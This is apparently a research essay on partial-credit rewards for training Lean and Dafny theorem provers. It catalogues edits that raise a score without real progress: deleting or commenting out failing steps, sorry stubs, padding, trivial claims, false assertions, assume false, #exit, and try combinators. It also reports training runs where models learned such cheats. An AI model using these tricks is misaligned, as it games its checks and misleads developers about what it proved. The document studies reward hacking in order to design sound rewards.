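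That figure is pessimistic. It covers only the unsolved theorems, some of which seem to be unprovable as stated, and a search program tries many tactics that are likely to fail. But a prover with a failure rate close to that would almost never reach the later steps of a long proof, so it would have little chance to learn them. Peano Player's rule therefore looks most useful for a prover whose tactics already work most of the time, or for one that can start training on easy theorems and move gradually to harder ones.

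## When does deleting part of a proof raise its score?

If a model can't fix a failing step, it can delete the step, which usually removes the error too. Whether this raises the score depends on the scoring rule and on how much of the remaining proof relied on the deleted step.

### Five edits to one failed proof

Here is a made-up example. The theorem assumes that p, q, r and s all hold, and regroups them.

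```
theorem regroup (p q r s : Prop) (h : p ∧ q ∧ r ∧ s) :
    (q ∧ r) ∧ s ∧ p := by
  have hp : p := h.1
  have hqr : q ∧ r := by
    constructor
    · assumption
    · assumption
  have hs : s := by
    assumption
  exact ⟨hqr, hs, hp⟩
```

The first step proves p. As in the `rotate` example, each of the three `assumption` lines fails with its own error. The proof is close to correct, since replacing those lines with `exact h.2.1`, `exact h.2.2.1` and `exact h.2.2.2` would complete it.

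Suppose the model makes one of these edits instead:

- It deletes the four-line block that proves `hqr`.
- It comments the block out, so that the text remains but Lean ignores it.
- It cuts the proof short after the first step.
- It keeps the claim `hqr : q ∧ r` but replaces its proof with `sorry`.
- It replaces the claim with `hqr : True`, which the tactic `trivial` proves.

The table lists the errors Lean should report under the rules described earlier, excluding style warnings. It counts each of q, r and s as an open goal if the text doesn't prove it, whether or not Lean prints it as one.

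| Version | Errors | `sorry` warnings | Open goals | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 failed tactics | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Block deleted | 1 unknown name, 1 failed tactic | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Block commented out | 1 unknown name, 1 failed tactic | 0 | 3 | 8, of which 4 are comments |
| Cut after the first step | 1 unsolved goal | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Block replaced with `sorry` | 1 failed tactic | 0 | 3 | 6 |
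| Claim replaced with `True` | 1 type mismatch, 1 failed tactic | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both failing blocks replaced with `sorry` | none | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every edit lowers the error count without proving anything new. Lean normally warns about `sorry` only when the theorem has no errors, so the version with one `sorry` gets no warning. A training program that uses the warning to detect `sorry` would therefore miss it in a proof that also contains an error.

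### Which rules reward which edits

The next table shows each version's score under the earlier rules. The error weights are still 2 for an unknown name, 1 for a failed tactic and 0.5 for an unsolved goal. A type mismatch also has a weight of 2 because it belongs to the same stage as an unknown name.

| Version | Raw count | Errors per line | Weighted by type | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | −0.375 | −3 | 0.5 |
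| Block deleted | −2 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Block commented out | −2 | −0.25 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Cut after the first step | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Block replaced with `sorry` | −1 | −0.17 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Claim replaced with `True` | −2 | −0.33 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Both failing blocks replaced with `sorry` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The per-line score for the commented version counts comments as lines. If it didn't, the score would be −0.5, as for deletion.)

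Suppose a proof has E errors in L lines, and an edit removes k of those errors, introduces m new ones and shortens the proof by d lines.

Deleting a block improves the raw count whenever the number of errors it removes, k, exceeds the number it causes, m. New errors mostly come from later lines that use the deleted fact. Deleting the `hqr` block removes two errors and causes one, so the count improves by one, while deleting the `hs` block would remove one and cause one, leaving the count unchanged. Dependencies therefore discourage deletion to some extent, but only weakly if the last line is an automatic tactic like `nlinarith`, which uses available facts without naming them. The model could then delete every block and cause at most one new error.

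The per-line score improves when

(k − m) / d > E / L

To raise the score, the edit has to remove more errors per deleted line than the proof has per line on average. Deleting the `hqr` block removes a net 0.25 errors per line, below the average of 0.375, so the score falls. Replacing the claim with `True` removes 0.5 per line, so the score rises. If the edit leaves the number of lines unchanged, as commenting out does, the condition is again k > m.

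A type-weighted score improves when the removed errors weigh more in total than the new ones. In the example, deletion leaves the score unchanged because one unknown name weighs as much as two failed tactics. If we swapped those two weights, deletion would improve the score.

The stage score is harder to raise, because the model has to remove every error of the worst kind without causing another equally bad one. Cutting the proof short usually does this. If the steps before the first error all ran and did not split the goal, a cut just before that error leaves a single unsolved goal. The raw-count score then rises if the original had at least two errors, and the stage score rises to 0.75 unless unsolved goals were already the only problem. The model can make this edit without doing any mathematics, as long as it can roughly locate the first error.

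Scoring by a raw error count could hurt attempts that are nearly correct. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) shows a Lean report for a 1990 Putnam problem with at least five errors, including four unsolved goals. One cause was a factorial sign applied to an integer instead of a natural number. The model's next version of the proof passed. Under a raw count, a one-line stub would have scored −1 and this attempt −5 or lower. In a GRPO group where the other attempts had five errors each, the stub would get the same advantage as a lone accepted proof.

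### Padding a proof with harmless steps

A per-line score discourages some deletions, but it rewards adding harmless lines. Adding n such lines changes the score from −E/L to −E/(L + n), which approaches zero as n grows.

The original proof has three errors in eight lines. A better attempt with one error in eight lines would score −0.125. Adding 17 harmless lines to the original gives it three errors in 25 lines and a score of −0.12, which is higher than the better attempt's score.

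The model can also combine the two tricks. If it cuts the proof after the first step and adds 19 harmless lines, the result still proves only p and has one error in 20 lines. It scores higher than the original under all four rules, with a raw count of −1, a per-line score of −0.05, a weighted score of −0.5 and a stage score of 0.75.

*FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for models that judge Lean proofs, includes a category of long incorrect proofs. One example has two correct `have` steps before a last line that a comment marks as failing. (Lean might accept that line, because the goal is very simple.) If the line fails, the proof gets −0.33 per line, and deleting the two correct steps lowers this to −1.

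Some padding is easy to detect. Lean has a check for tactics that don't change the proof state, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten proofs, uses it to remove such tactics. A training program could do the same before counting lines. But a useless `have` step adds a fact to the proof state, so this check doesn't catch it. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI agent formalizing statistical learning theory in Lean, needs a separate cleanup pass for `have` steps that the agent left behind while exploring. That project cleans up proofs that already compile, whereas in a failed proof, an unused fact might have been useful later.

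Counting successes instead of errors has a similar weakness. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks failed attempts to verify Rust programs with a tool called Verus. An attempt ranks higher if Verus has verified more of its proof obligations (the separate conditions that the program must satisfy), and the number of errors only breaks ties. Deleting a failed part can therefore move an attempt above another with the same number of verified obligations. Adding an easy lemma would do more, because one extra verified obligation outranks any difference in errors.

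Genuine repairs add obligations too. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a program went from five verified obligations and one error to nine verified obligations and no errors, so a rule against adding obligations would block real progress. They use the ranking to learn which error to repair first, not to reward the model that writes the repairs, so their system doesn't reward that model for adding needless obligations.

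### Observed cases from program verifiers

The results so far are derived from the scoring rules. They show which edits would raise the score, but not whether a model would find those edits during training. Most of the evidence on whether models find them comes from Dafny.

*Re:Form* provides the clearest case. Its models received working Dafny code and had to write a specification, which states what the code requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and on whether Dafny could verify the specification, the models left out clauses that Dafny couldn't verify and wrote trivial specifications. The share of specifications that passed verification rose, while the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling.

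Leaving a clause out of a specification is similar to deleting a failing block from a proof. It is often easier, because a proof usually uses its intermediate facts later, while nothing else in a specification might depend on the clause. In that case, m in the notation above is zero, and deleting a failed clause always raises the score.

*Re:Form* added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. This stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate.

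*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged reward for the same task. A candidate earns 0.05 if Dafny code can be extracted from the answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. The last 0.50 depends on how many wrong behaviours the specification rules out. For a method that should return the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], one test is whether the specification rejects an answer of 100.

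Without further rules, a specification that says only `ensures true` would earn 0.50, because it verifies despite rejecting nothing. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. In a GRPO group where every other attempt failed this way, training would reinforce the empty specification as strongly as a lone success. Huang and colleagues say they set the reward for empty specifications to zero because these would otherwise outscore serious attempts. They report no run without that rule, so its effect on what a model learns is untested.

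Their other experiments do show that the content of the reward matters. They removed the reward for rejecting wrong behaviours and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the remaining stages. Its specifications rejected 19.1% of wrong behaviours, compared with 22.2% under the full reward and 17.8% before reinforcement learning. So the model didn't collapse into writing empty specifications, though the rule against them may still have been in force. Rewarding only content can also fail. When they instead removed the reward for passing verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

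Dependencies between methods also seem to discourage weak specifications. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called method's specification, so a weak specification can make a correct caller fail. Huang and colleagues think this is why their reward for stronger specifications also raised the share that verified.

### What partial credit did in the Dafny thesis

Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tests partial credit more directly. In its single-turn run, a 7-billion-parameter model received a fixed specification and wrote the program and its proof in one attempt. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only built. To earn either reward, it also had to pass a check for cheating. The training had no KL penalty.

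The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but Tan found that the model's outputs for five of these problems had become short and repetitive. Some exploited a weak specification. For example, a problem about packing cowbells required only a result of at least zero, so the model returned zero. Others called a helper function that already computed the answer. The outputs also drifted towards code that only builds.

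Only the drift is due to partial credit. A program that returns zero for the cowbell problem satisfies the specification, so it would also earn a binary reward. Partial credit could account for at most about 0.05 of the 0.581 average, because even if every program that failed verification had built, at least 53% of programs would have had to verify to reach that average.

The follow-up run is more worrying. Tan removed problems whose specifications were unfaithful, trivial or gave away too much of the answer, which left 1,149 tasks. Held-out reward rose to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097, while training reward fell to 0.090. Both final figures are just below 0.1, which is what a model would earn if nearly all its programs built but none verified. The thesis reports the final result as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, which would give the same average if none of the other programs built. The averages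 therefore fit either real but limited ability or a collapse into programs that only build. Separate counts of verified programs and programs that only built would show which occurred.

### Have Lean provers done this?

There seem to be no published reports of a Lean prover learning to delete or stub out part of a failed proof for a better score. This is weak evidence that provers wouldn't learn to, because rejected proofs usually all get the same reward, as they did in the work by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Under such a reward, deleting a failed block doesn't raise the score unless the result passes, so training doesn't encourage it.

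Lean provers have exploited binary rewards when the check for success had a gap. During the training of the LongCat prover, the share of proofs that passed rose suddenly at around step 80. Its developers found that they were checking only that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could edit everything around the theorem. They found nine kinds of cheating and wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem. They resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward.

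The table compares the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Model trained with the gap | Model trained with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

For the model trained with the gap, about 71% of the proofs that passed the original checks were fake. The model trained with the fix had fewer apparent successes but many more real ones.

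Two of the nine tricks resemble the edits above. One replaces the target theorem with a trivial statement, much like replacing a hard claim with `True`. Another cuts the file short with `#exit`, which makes Lean ignore everything after it, including the real theorem. Both tricks make a whole file pass rather than improving the score of a failed proof, but they show that a large prover can find such edits when they are rewarded.

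*LongCat-Flash-Prover* also uses a raw error count, though not as a reward. If every attempt at a problem fails, its developers pick the one with the fewest errors and let the model revise it using Lean's feedback. This rule would choose a stub with one error over a nearly complete proof with three. They keep only sequences that end in an accepted proof, so a badly chosen starting point should mostly waste computation.

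Language models may already tend to give up on proofs with many errors. *AI4SLT* reports that its agent abandoned such proofs by default. The largest improvement the project's developers noticed came from telling the agent to fix errors one at a time and to change the proof only when confident that it was wrong. The agent was not being trained on a reward, and it may have been starting again instead of leaving a stub. But reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, so I expect a prover trained on an error count to find at least some of the deletions that raise its score.

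### Simple defences and their gaps

Commenting out part of a proof is the easiest edit to deal with. The training program can remove comments before it counts lines, which turns the edit into an ordinary deletion.

Counting each `sorry` placeholder as an error isn't enough, because one `sorry` can replace a block with many errors. In the example, the version with one `sorry` would have two errors instead of one, still fewer than the original three. A safer rule gives any proof that contains `sorry` the lowest possible score. This rule still depends on finding every placeholder, and *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* describes a Lean 4.9.0 bug that let some go unreported.

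The strict rule also penalizes legitimate uses of `sorry`. In *h1* (2026), a Lean agent can leave `sorry` in its working file, and the system reports the unsolved goal at each one. Only the final submission must contain none. A developer who wants a prover to outline hard proofs first would similarly need to distinguish drafts from final answers.

Cutting a proof short can raise its score because an unsolved goal usually carries a small penalty. Increasing that penalty helps, but it has to exceed the total penalty for the errors that the cut removes. If a proof has ten failed tactics, the penalty for an unsolved goal would have to be larger than the penalty for all ten together. A proof in which every tactic works but one goal remains open would then score worse than the one with ten failures.

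Comparing statements can catch a model that replaces a hard claim with a trivial one, but only when the developer has the original claim to compare with. The developer has the theorem statement, but a prover normally chooses its own intermediate claims. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in program verification by fixing the list of obligations before the attempt starts, so the trivial invariant `true` earns nothing. Even for the theorem, the LongCat results show that comparing only the statement misses changes to the definitions it relies on.

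A reference specification can also be too weak. Huang and colleagues describe a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference required positive results to be correct but placed no requirement on negative ones. A model trained with a reward like the one in *Re:Form* added a requirement that the method find a match if it is in the first position. The model's specification was stronger than the reference, so it received full credit, although it still allowed the method to miss a match anywhere else in the list.

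A rule against removing claims would prevent plain deletion better than a minimum length, which a model can meet by padding, but deletion is sometimes correct. *BlueprintRepair* (2026), a system for repairing outlines of Lean proofs, keeps the target theorem fixed and tells the model when Lean has refuted an intermediate claim. The model is supposed to drop or replace that claim, since it can't be proved. A ban on deletion would penalize this repair, while an error count would reward both this repair and deletions that remove useful work.

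## Can a score be built that deletion does not raise?

Deleting part of a proof can raise its score because the model controls how much there is to get wrong. Ma and colleagues remove that control by fixing the list of things to prove before the model starts. They train models on the output of program verifiers rather than Lean, but theirs is the most thorough published attempt at a graded reward that a model can't raise by doing less.

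### Scoring against a fixed list

A program for a verifier like Dafny consists of a specification, code, and proof annotations, which are hints that help the verifier prove that the code meets the specification. The verifier uses an automatic solver to check the proof obligations and reports the kind and location of each one that fails.

Ma and colleagues use two tasks. In annotation repair, the model gets a specification and correct code, and writes the annotations. In code generation, it gets only the specification and writes both the code and the annotations.

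They sort the obligations into five categories:

- Postconditions are what a method guarantees when it returns.
- Preconditions are what must be true whenever the program calls a method.
- Safety conditions rule out errors like reading past the end of an array.
- Loop invariants must hold when a loop starts and after every pass.
- Termination conditions ensure that the program eventually stops.

Before the attempt, they run the verifier on the program that the model will receive and count the open obligations in each category. Call this count N for a given category. After the attempt, the verifier reports e failures in that category, and the category's score is

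r = max(0, N − e) / N

The obligation ratio is the weighted average of these scores over the categories where N is above zero. The table lists all the weights for the two tasks.

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

If a program doesn't compile, the verifier doesn't check its obligations and so reports no failures, which would give a perfect ratio of 1 under the formula. Ma and colleagues set the ratio to 0 in this case.

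Here is a made-up annotation repair problem. The list contains two postconditions, one safety condition and three loop invariants, so the weights add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. An honest attempt writes two correct invariants. With their help, the verifier proves one postcondition, the safety condition and two of the three invariants on the list. The ratio is

(0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 2/3) / 1.75 = 0.67

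The table compares this attempt with three others. The last column shows what would happen if the score were the share of the program's own conditions that the verifier could prove, including those the model added. Each invariant adds two such conditions: it must hold when the loop starts, and each pass must preserve it.

| Attempt | Obligation ratio | Share of its own conditions proved |
|---|---|---|
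| Honest partial proof | 0.67 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| All annotations deleted | 0 | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Ten copies of `invariant true` | 0 | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Doesn't compile | 0 | none checked |

Deleting everything returns the program to the state it was in when the obligations were counted, so the ratio is zero. The ten trivial invariants also score zero, because none of them is on the list or helps to prove anything on it. Under the other rule, they would score slightly higher than the honest attempt.

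### Checking facts that the specification doesn't mention

A specification defines what a program must achieve, but not which loop invariants its proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these invariants from a reference proof and call them hidden probes because they are not shown to the model. They insert each probe into the model's program where it appeared in the reference proof, and the verifier tests whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

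If they insert the probe in the obvious way, by adding the reference invariant to the model's loop as one more invariant, the probe can help to prove itself. This is because a verifier checking that a pass through the loop preserves the invariants assumes that all of them held before the pass.

Suppose `i` and `count` start at zero and a loop adds 1 to both on every pass. The reference invariant is `count == i`, but the model has written only `invariant true`. If we add the reference invariant to the loop as a probe, the verifier can prove it because the variables start equal and each pass keeps them equal. The probe succeeds even though the model contributed nothing.

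Ma and colleagues avoid this by inserting each probe as a separate assertion at the start of the loop body, so the verifier has only the model's invariants to work with. In the example, `true` does not constrain `count`, so the probe fails. They tested both methods on programs with only trivial invariants. More than half of the probes succeeded when inserted as invariants, and roughly a third as many succeeded as assertions.

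They also drop any probe that the verifier can prove before the model has written anything. This removes about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs they use for training and testing. Most of its repair problems have no probes left, so for those the ratio depends only on the program's own obligations.

### Why the weights matter, and where they fail

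Ma and colleagues found that weighting all conditions equally could give a nearly empty attempt the same score as one that made real progress. In a code generation problem with two postconditions, two preconditions, two safety conditions and one termination condition, one attempt might be very simple code that satisfies the five easier conditions but neither postcondition. Another might prove one postcondition but leave one array access unproved, so it would also meet five of the seven conditions.

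With equal weights, both attempts score 0.75. With the weights in the table, the simple code scores 0.56 and the more useful attempt scores 0.67. The order is now right, but code that does almost nothing still gets more than half the available credit.

The weights don't completely rule out deletion. The formula averages within each category, so each obligation is worth its category's weight divided by the number of obligations there. A safety condition can therefore be worth more than a postcondition.

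For example, suppose a problem has three postconditions and one safety condition. An attempt proves one postcondition using a loop with an unproved array access. Its ratio is (1 × 1/3 + 0) / 1.5 = 0.22. Deleting the loop loses the postcondition but also removes the safety failure, so the ratio rises to (0 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33.

Adding up the weighted obligations without averaging within categories would fix this case, because the deletion would lower the ratio from 0.29 to 0.14. But on a problem with dozens of easy safety conditions, most of the credit would then come from those conditions.

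### The full score

The obligation ratio can't prevent every kind of cheating. A model could weaken the specification, or use a command that tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof. An audit therefore checks every submission for both, and the full score is

s = obligation ratio − 1 if the audit fails − 3 if the program assumes something it should prove + 2 if the program honestly verifies

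This produces the following order.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest attempt that doesn't verify | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Assumes part of what it should prove | −2 or lower |

The penalty for not submitting is there because most early attempts score close to zero. Without it, models submitted less and less often over the first twenty training steps. (A model can submit several times, but it gets one reward for the whole episode, based on its best submission.)

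One logged episode shows why the audit has to override the verifier. The model submitted an almost empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to check. The obligation ratio was 0.4, and the audit lowered the score to −0.6. The model then restored the program, added the missing invariant and earned the full 3 points.

In another episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy because it required a method to find a whole number whose square lies strictly between two bounds, even when no such number exists. The model identified the problem and wrote `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything. Dafny reported success with an obligation ratio of 1, so the model would have scored 3 points without the audit. It scored −3 because it had also changed the specification. On its next turn, the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass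 the check, but ran out of space before submitting anything.

Early in training, the audit rejected between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rejection rate later fell to almost zero. Some of the failures were probably accidents. The audit also rejected a model once for rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and another time for leaving its reasoning in the program text. So the fall partly reflects models learning to follow instructions.

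It also covers only violations the audit can detect. The check for assumptions searches for a list of known commands, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as good as that list. Tan's thesis on Dafny, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, warns that a rising reward may partly come from programs that change the problem and still pass the checks.

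### How much did the graded reward help?

The main comparison used a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench. One run used the full score, and another used a binary reward of 1 for an honestly verified program and 0 for anything else. Both runs had the same environment, training settings and number of steps. The table shows the share of held-out problems that each model solved.

| Training | Annotation repair (129 problems) | Code generation (124 problems) |
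|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Full score | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, the full score solved 116 problems and the binary reward solved 88. On annotation repair, they effectively tied, at 99 and 97.

The code generation runs also used a helper model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen. It rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the main model received the higher of the two scores. The binary run had a similar helper, trained with the binary reward. Even without a helper, the model trained on the full score solved 88.7%, so the helper doesn't explain most of the gap.

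This is much stronger evidence for a graded reward than anything from Lean so far. The difference of 28 problems is too large to be sampling noise. However, each result comes from one training run, and the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the held-out problems.

It is less clear why the full score helped so much. Ma and colleagues point to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives no signal. But this doesn't explain why the full score helped with only one of the two tasks, since the untrained model was almost equally good at both. Code generation may have had more problems that the model always failed, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often whole groups failed.

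Besides giving partial credit, the full score penalizes changed specifications and ranks a failed honest attempt above a dishonest one, while the binary reward gives both attempts zero. A third run with the penalties but no partial credit would show how much the obligation ratio contributes.

The most interesting case for hard theorems is SWE-Proof, a set of verification problems based on changes to real Python projects. On its annotation repair task, the untrained model solved 3.1% of problems and the trained model solved 68.8%. Partial credit must have supplied most of the early signal, since almost nothing verified at first, but there was no run with a binary reward for comparison. The test may also have been small, because those percentages match 1 and 22 problems out of 32, although Ma and colleagues describe a held-out set of 58.

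### How a false claim can raise the ratio

The obligation ratio counts an obligation as met if the verifier doesn't report it as failed. A model can therefore raise the ratio by making a failure disappear from the verifier's report, even without deleting anything.

According to Dafny's guide to verification, Dafny treats every `assert` statement as a known fact in the code after it, even when it couldn't prove the assertion. So if a postcondition fails, the model can assert the same claim just before the method returns. Dafny reports that the assertion failed, but then uses it to prove the postcondition. The list has no entry for assertions that the model adds, so the ratio rises.

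This happened in an episode about a method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model's first attempt had a ratio of 0.33. It then added an invariant that the proof needed, which left only the postcondition unproved and raised the ratio to 0.67. Next, it asserted that its counter matched the number of occurrences in the whole array. Dafny couldn't prove the assertion, but the postcondition error disappeared and the ratio rose to 1.

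That assertion helped locate the problem, and the model completed the proof on its next turn. In another episode with the same method, the model reached a ratio of 1 on its second turn but never finished the proof. It made 18 submissions over 21 turns, most of them small variations on the same failed assertion. Twice, it added a line that produced what looks like a syntax error, and the ratio stayed at 1.

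False loop invariants can have the same effect. In a third episode, the model had to find two numbers in an array that add up to a given sum. Its first algorithm works only on sorted arrays, and this one wasn't sorted. Dafny reported four invariant errors, but the ratio was 1 because the list for code generation comes from the specification, which contains no loops. One of the false invariants also contradicted the condition for leaving the loop, so Dafny could prove anything after the loop. When the model switched to a correct algorithm without annotations, its own ratio fell to 0.67. The helper model then supplied the missing annotations, and the episode earned 3 points.

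These are a few cases from nine published episodes, so they don't show how often this happens. A verified program always scores at least 2, so a false claim can't outrank a real solution. But Ma and colleagues use standard GRPO, with groups of eight for this model. If seven attempts score 0.67 and a false assertion raises the eighth to 1, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had verified. One possible fix is to remove every annotation that failed, run the verifier again and calculate the ratio from the second run.

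### Why Lean has no ready list

Ma and colleagues say their setting does not include provers like Lean. A Dafny specification usually contains several separate requirements, while a Lean theorem starts with a single goal. The proof script creates the other goals, so their number depends on the proof the model writes. If the fixed list contains only the original theorem, the obligation ratio is 1 when Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the binary reward.

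The audit would be easier to transfer to Lean, because Lean's axiom check can replace the search for forbidden commands. But it works less well on failed proofs, because it doesn't distinguish a `sorry` that Lean inserts after an error from one that the model wrote.

Some theorems do come with a natural list of parts to prove. Proving the `regroup` theorem from the previous section means proving q, r, s and p, so a developer could require four separate proofs and score the share that pass. The original attempt proved only p, so it would get 1/4, and so would every edit in that section, from deleting a block to inserting `sorry`.

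Program verification can supply longer lists. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) poses the conditions that a program must satisfy as theorems for proof assistants, including Lean. A developer could score a model by the share of a program's conditions it proves. But each condition is still a theorem with a binary result, and a hard one can require a long proof. Most mathematical theorems, such as inequalities or existence claims, don't split up this way.

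### Using a reference proof

The closest equivalent of hidden probes would be the intermediate facts in a known proof. The human-written proofs in the APRIL dataset have about nine `have` steps each, enough for a useful list. The training program could first remove any step that an automatic tactic can prove from the theorem's assumptions, as Ma and colleagues drop probes that need no work.

This needs an existing proof, so it can't help with unproved theorems. It also favours one route to the result. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts reviewed marking schemes that a language model had written for competition problems. The schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution and missed other approaches. For one problem from a 2024 competition, the official scheme based marks on the strength of the bound the student proved,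 while the generated one followed the steps of the official solution.

The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma. Lean can prevent this by requiring a proof of each lemma, but it can't easily recognize a different lemma that would serve the same purpose.

In Ma and colleagues' annotation repair task, the code is fixed, so every probe has a definite place in the program, and Dafny's solver automatically checks whether the model's annotations imply the probe. The method would be harder to apply to Lean, because a Lean proof has no such fixed places and someone would have to choose a tactic to derive the reference lemma from the model's facts. If the tactic is too weak, a good proof gets no credit for a fact it has effectively established.

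### Using a fixed outline

If the developer fixes an outline of intermediate statements in advance, the model can earn credit for each one it proves. Deleting a statement from the proof doesn't raise the score because the statement stays in the outline, and a trivial replacement earns no credit because it doesn't match the original statement.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) uses something similar early in training. A large general model breaks a theorem into smaller statements, and the prover gets an additional reward for including all of them in its final proof. The main reward is still binary. The additional reward discourages the prover from dropping steps, but it doesn't measure how many steps a failed proof gets right.

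Lean makes it fairly easy to score the parts separately. *Seed-Prover* (2025) has its model write lemmas before the main theorem, and Lean can compile each one independently. An error in one lemma then doesn't hide errors in another, and the results show which lemmas are proved. The model chooses the lemmas, though, so a training reward would need a fixed list of lemmas before counting.

For part of its training data, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* selected theorems for which a smaller prover had already proved every step, so those outlines were known to work. An outline for an unsolved theorem, however, might contain a false statement, and a score based on a fixed list of statements would penalize the model for dropping it. The developer must also require a proof that the statements together imply the theorem, or the model could earn most of the credit for facts that don't help prove it.

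The quality of an outline is harder to score when the model writes the outline itself. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a language model grade outlines on how well they break up the problem, how valuable the lemmas are and what share of the valid lemmas the main proof uses. The model that writes the outline controls which lemmas count toward that share. If a proof uses two of three valid lemmas, deleting the unused one raises the share from 67% to 100%. The deletion may be harmless, or it may remove a lemma that a better proof would have needed.

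*IneqAgent* has the opposite bias when it chooses which unfinished proof to work on. Its formula counts newly added `have` and `lemma` lines as signs of structure and leaves their validity to a separate check. If the formula were used as a training reward, it would encourage padding.

### Measuring how much simpler the remaining work is

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, train a model to prove in Lean that programs meet their specifications. They keep the theorem fixed and let the model choose the lemmas. The model first proposes lemmas, along with a proof that they imply the theorem, and proves the lemmas later.

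The reward is zero unless Lean accepts the proof of the theorem from the lemmas and that proof uses every lemma. It is also zero if testing on random inputs finds a counterexample to any lemma. These rules block the simplest tricks, such as deleting a lemma that the proof needs or replacing it with `True`, because the remaining lemmas then no longer imply the theorem.

For proposals that pass, the reward depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. Li and colleagues measure complexity by counting the logical and program operators in a statement. If the theorem has complexity D and the lemmas have complexities d₁ to d_k, the reward is

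max(0, 1 − T log(e^(d₁/T) + … + e^(d_k/T)) / D)

The middle part is close to the complexity of the hardest lemma, and T controls how much the other lemmas count. In one of their examples, a theorem with complexity 18 splits into lemmas with complexities 7 and 8. With T = 1 (a value picked for illustration), the reward is 1 − 8.31/18 = 0.54. Adding a useless lemma lowers the reward slightly.

The number of operators, however, is a crude measure of difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem is very short but took more than 350 years to prove. A model that could write its own definitions might also hide a complicated statement behind a single new name. Random testing suits claims about lists and whole numbers but is much less useful for abstract mathematics, where there may be no practical way to generate examples.

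The reward can also be sparse. In 45% to 59% of attempts to split a goal into lemmas, depending on the benchmark, Lean rejected the proof of the goal from those lemmas. In 32% to 46% of complete runs, at least one lemma turned out to be false. If every proposal in a group fails these checks, the group gives no signal, as with a binary reward.

Li and colleagues report that, given one solved and one unsolved problem, a version of this score ranks them correctly about 90% of the time. But these are different theorems, and shorter ones may simply be easier. GRPO compares several proposals for the same theorem, so it matters more whether the better-scoring proposal is also easier to finish.

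Reinforcement learning with this reward had a small effect. On 189 verification problems, the model solved 66.1% within 32 tries before this stage and 68.8% after it. With fewer tries, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or two to six problems. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one run, and the model also learned from completed proofs during this stage, so the gain may not come entirely from the reward.

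## Which tactics fail without an error, and does a graded reward favour them?

A model can also get rid of an error without deleting the failing step. Some combinators, which are tactics that control how other tactics run, ignore failures. If the model wraps the failing step in one of these, Lean reports nothing about it.

### What combinators do with a failure

The table follows the descriptions in The Lean Language Reference, where `t` and `u` stand for any tactic.

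| Combinator | What happens when the inner tactic fails |
|---|---|
| `try t` | It succeeds anyway and leaves the goal as it was |
| `first \| t \| u` | It moves on to `u`, and fails only if every option fails |
| `repeat t` | It undoes the failed round, stops and succeeds |
| `any_goals t` | It fails only if `t` fails on every goal |
| `all_goals t` | It fails if `t` fails on any goal |
| `t <;> u` | It fails if `u` fails on any goal that `t` produced |

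`try` hides every failure of its inner tactic, and `repeat` succeeds even if its inner tactic never works. Combining them with other tactics hides more failures. For example, `all_goals t` fails if `t` fails on any goal, but `all_goals try t` succeeds even if `t` fails on every goal.

Lean's combinators don't distinguish between reasons for failure, so `try exact hq` hides an unknown name just as `try nlinarith` hides a failed search. Only parse errors are always reported, because the parser runs before any tactic.

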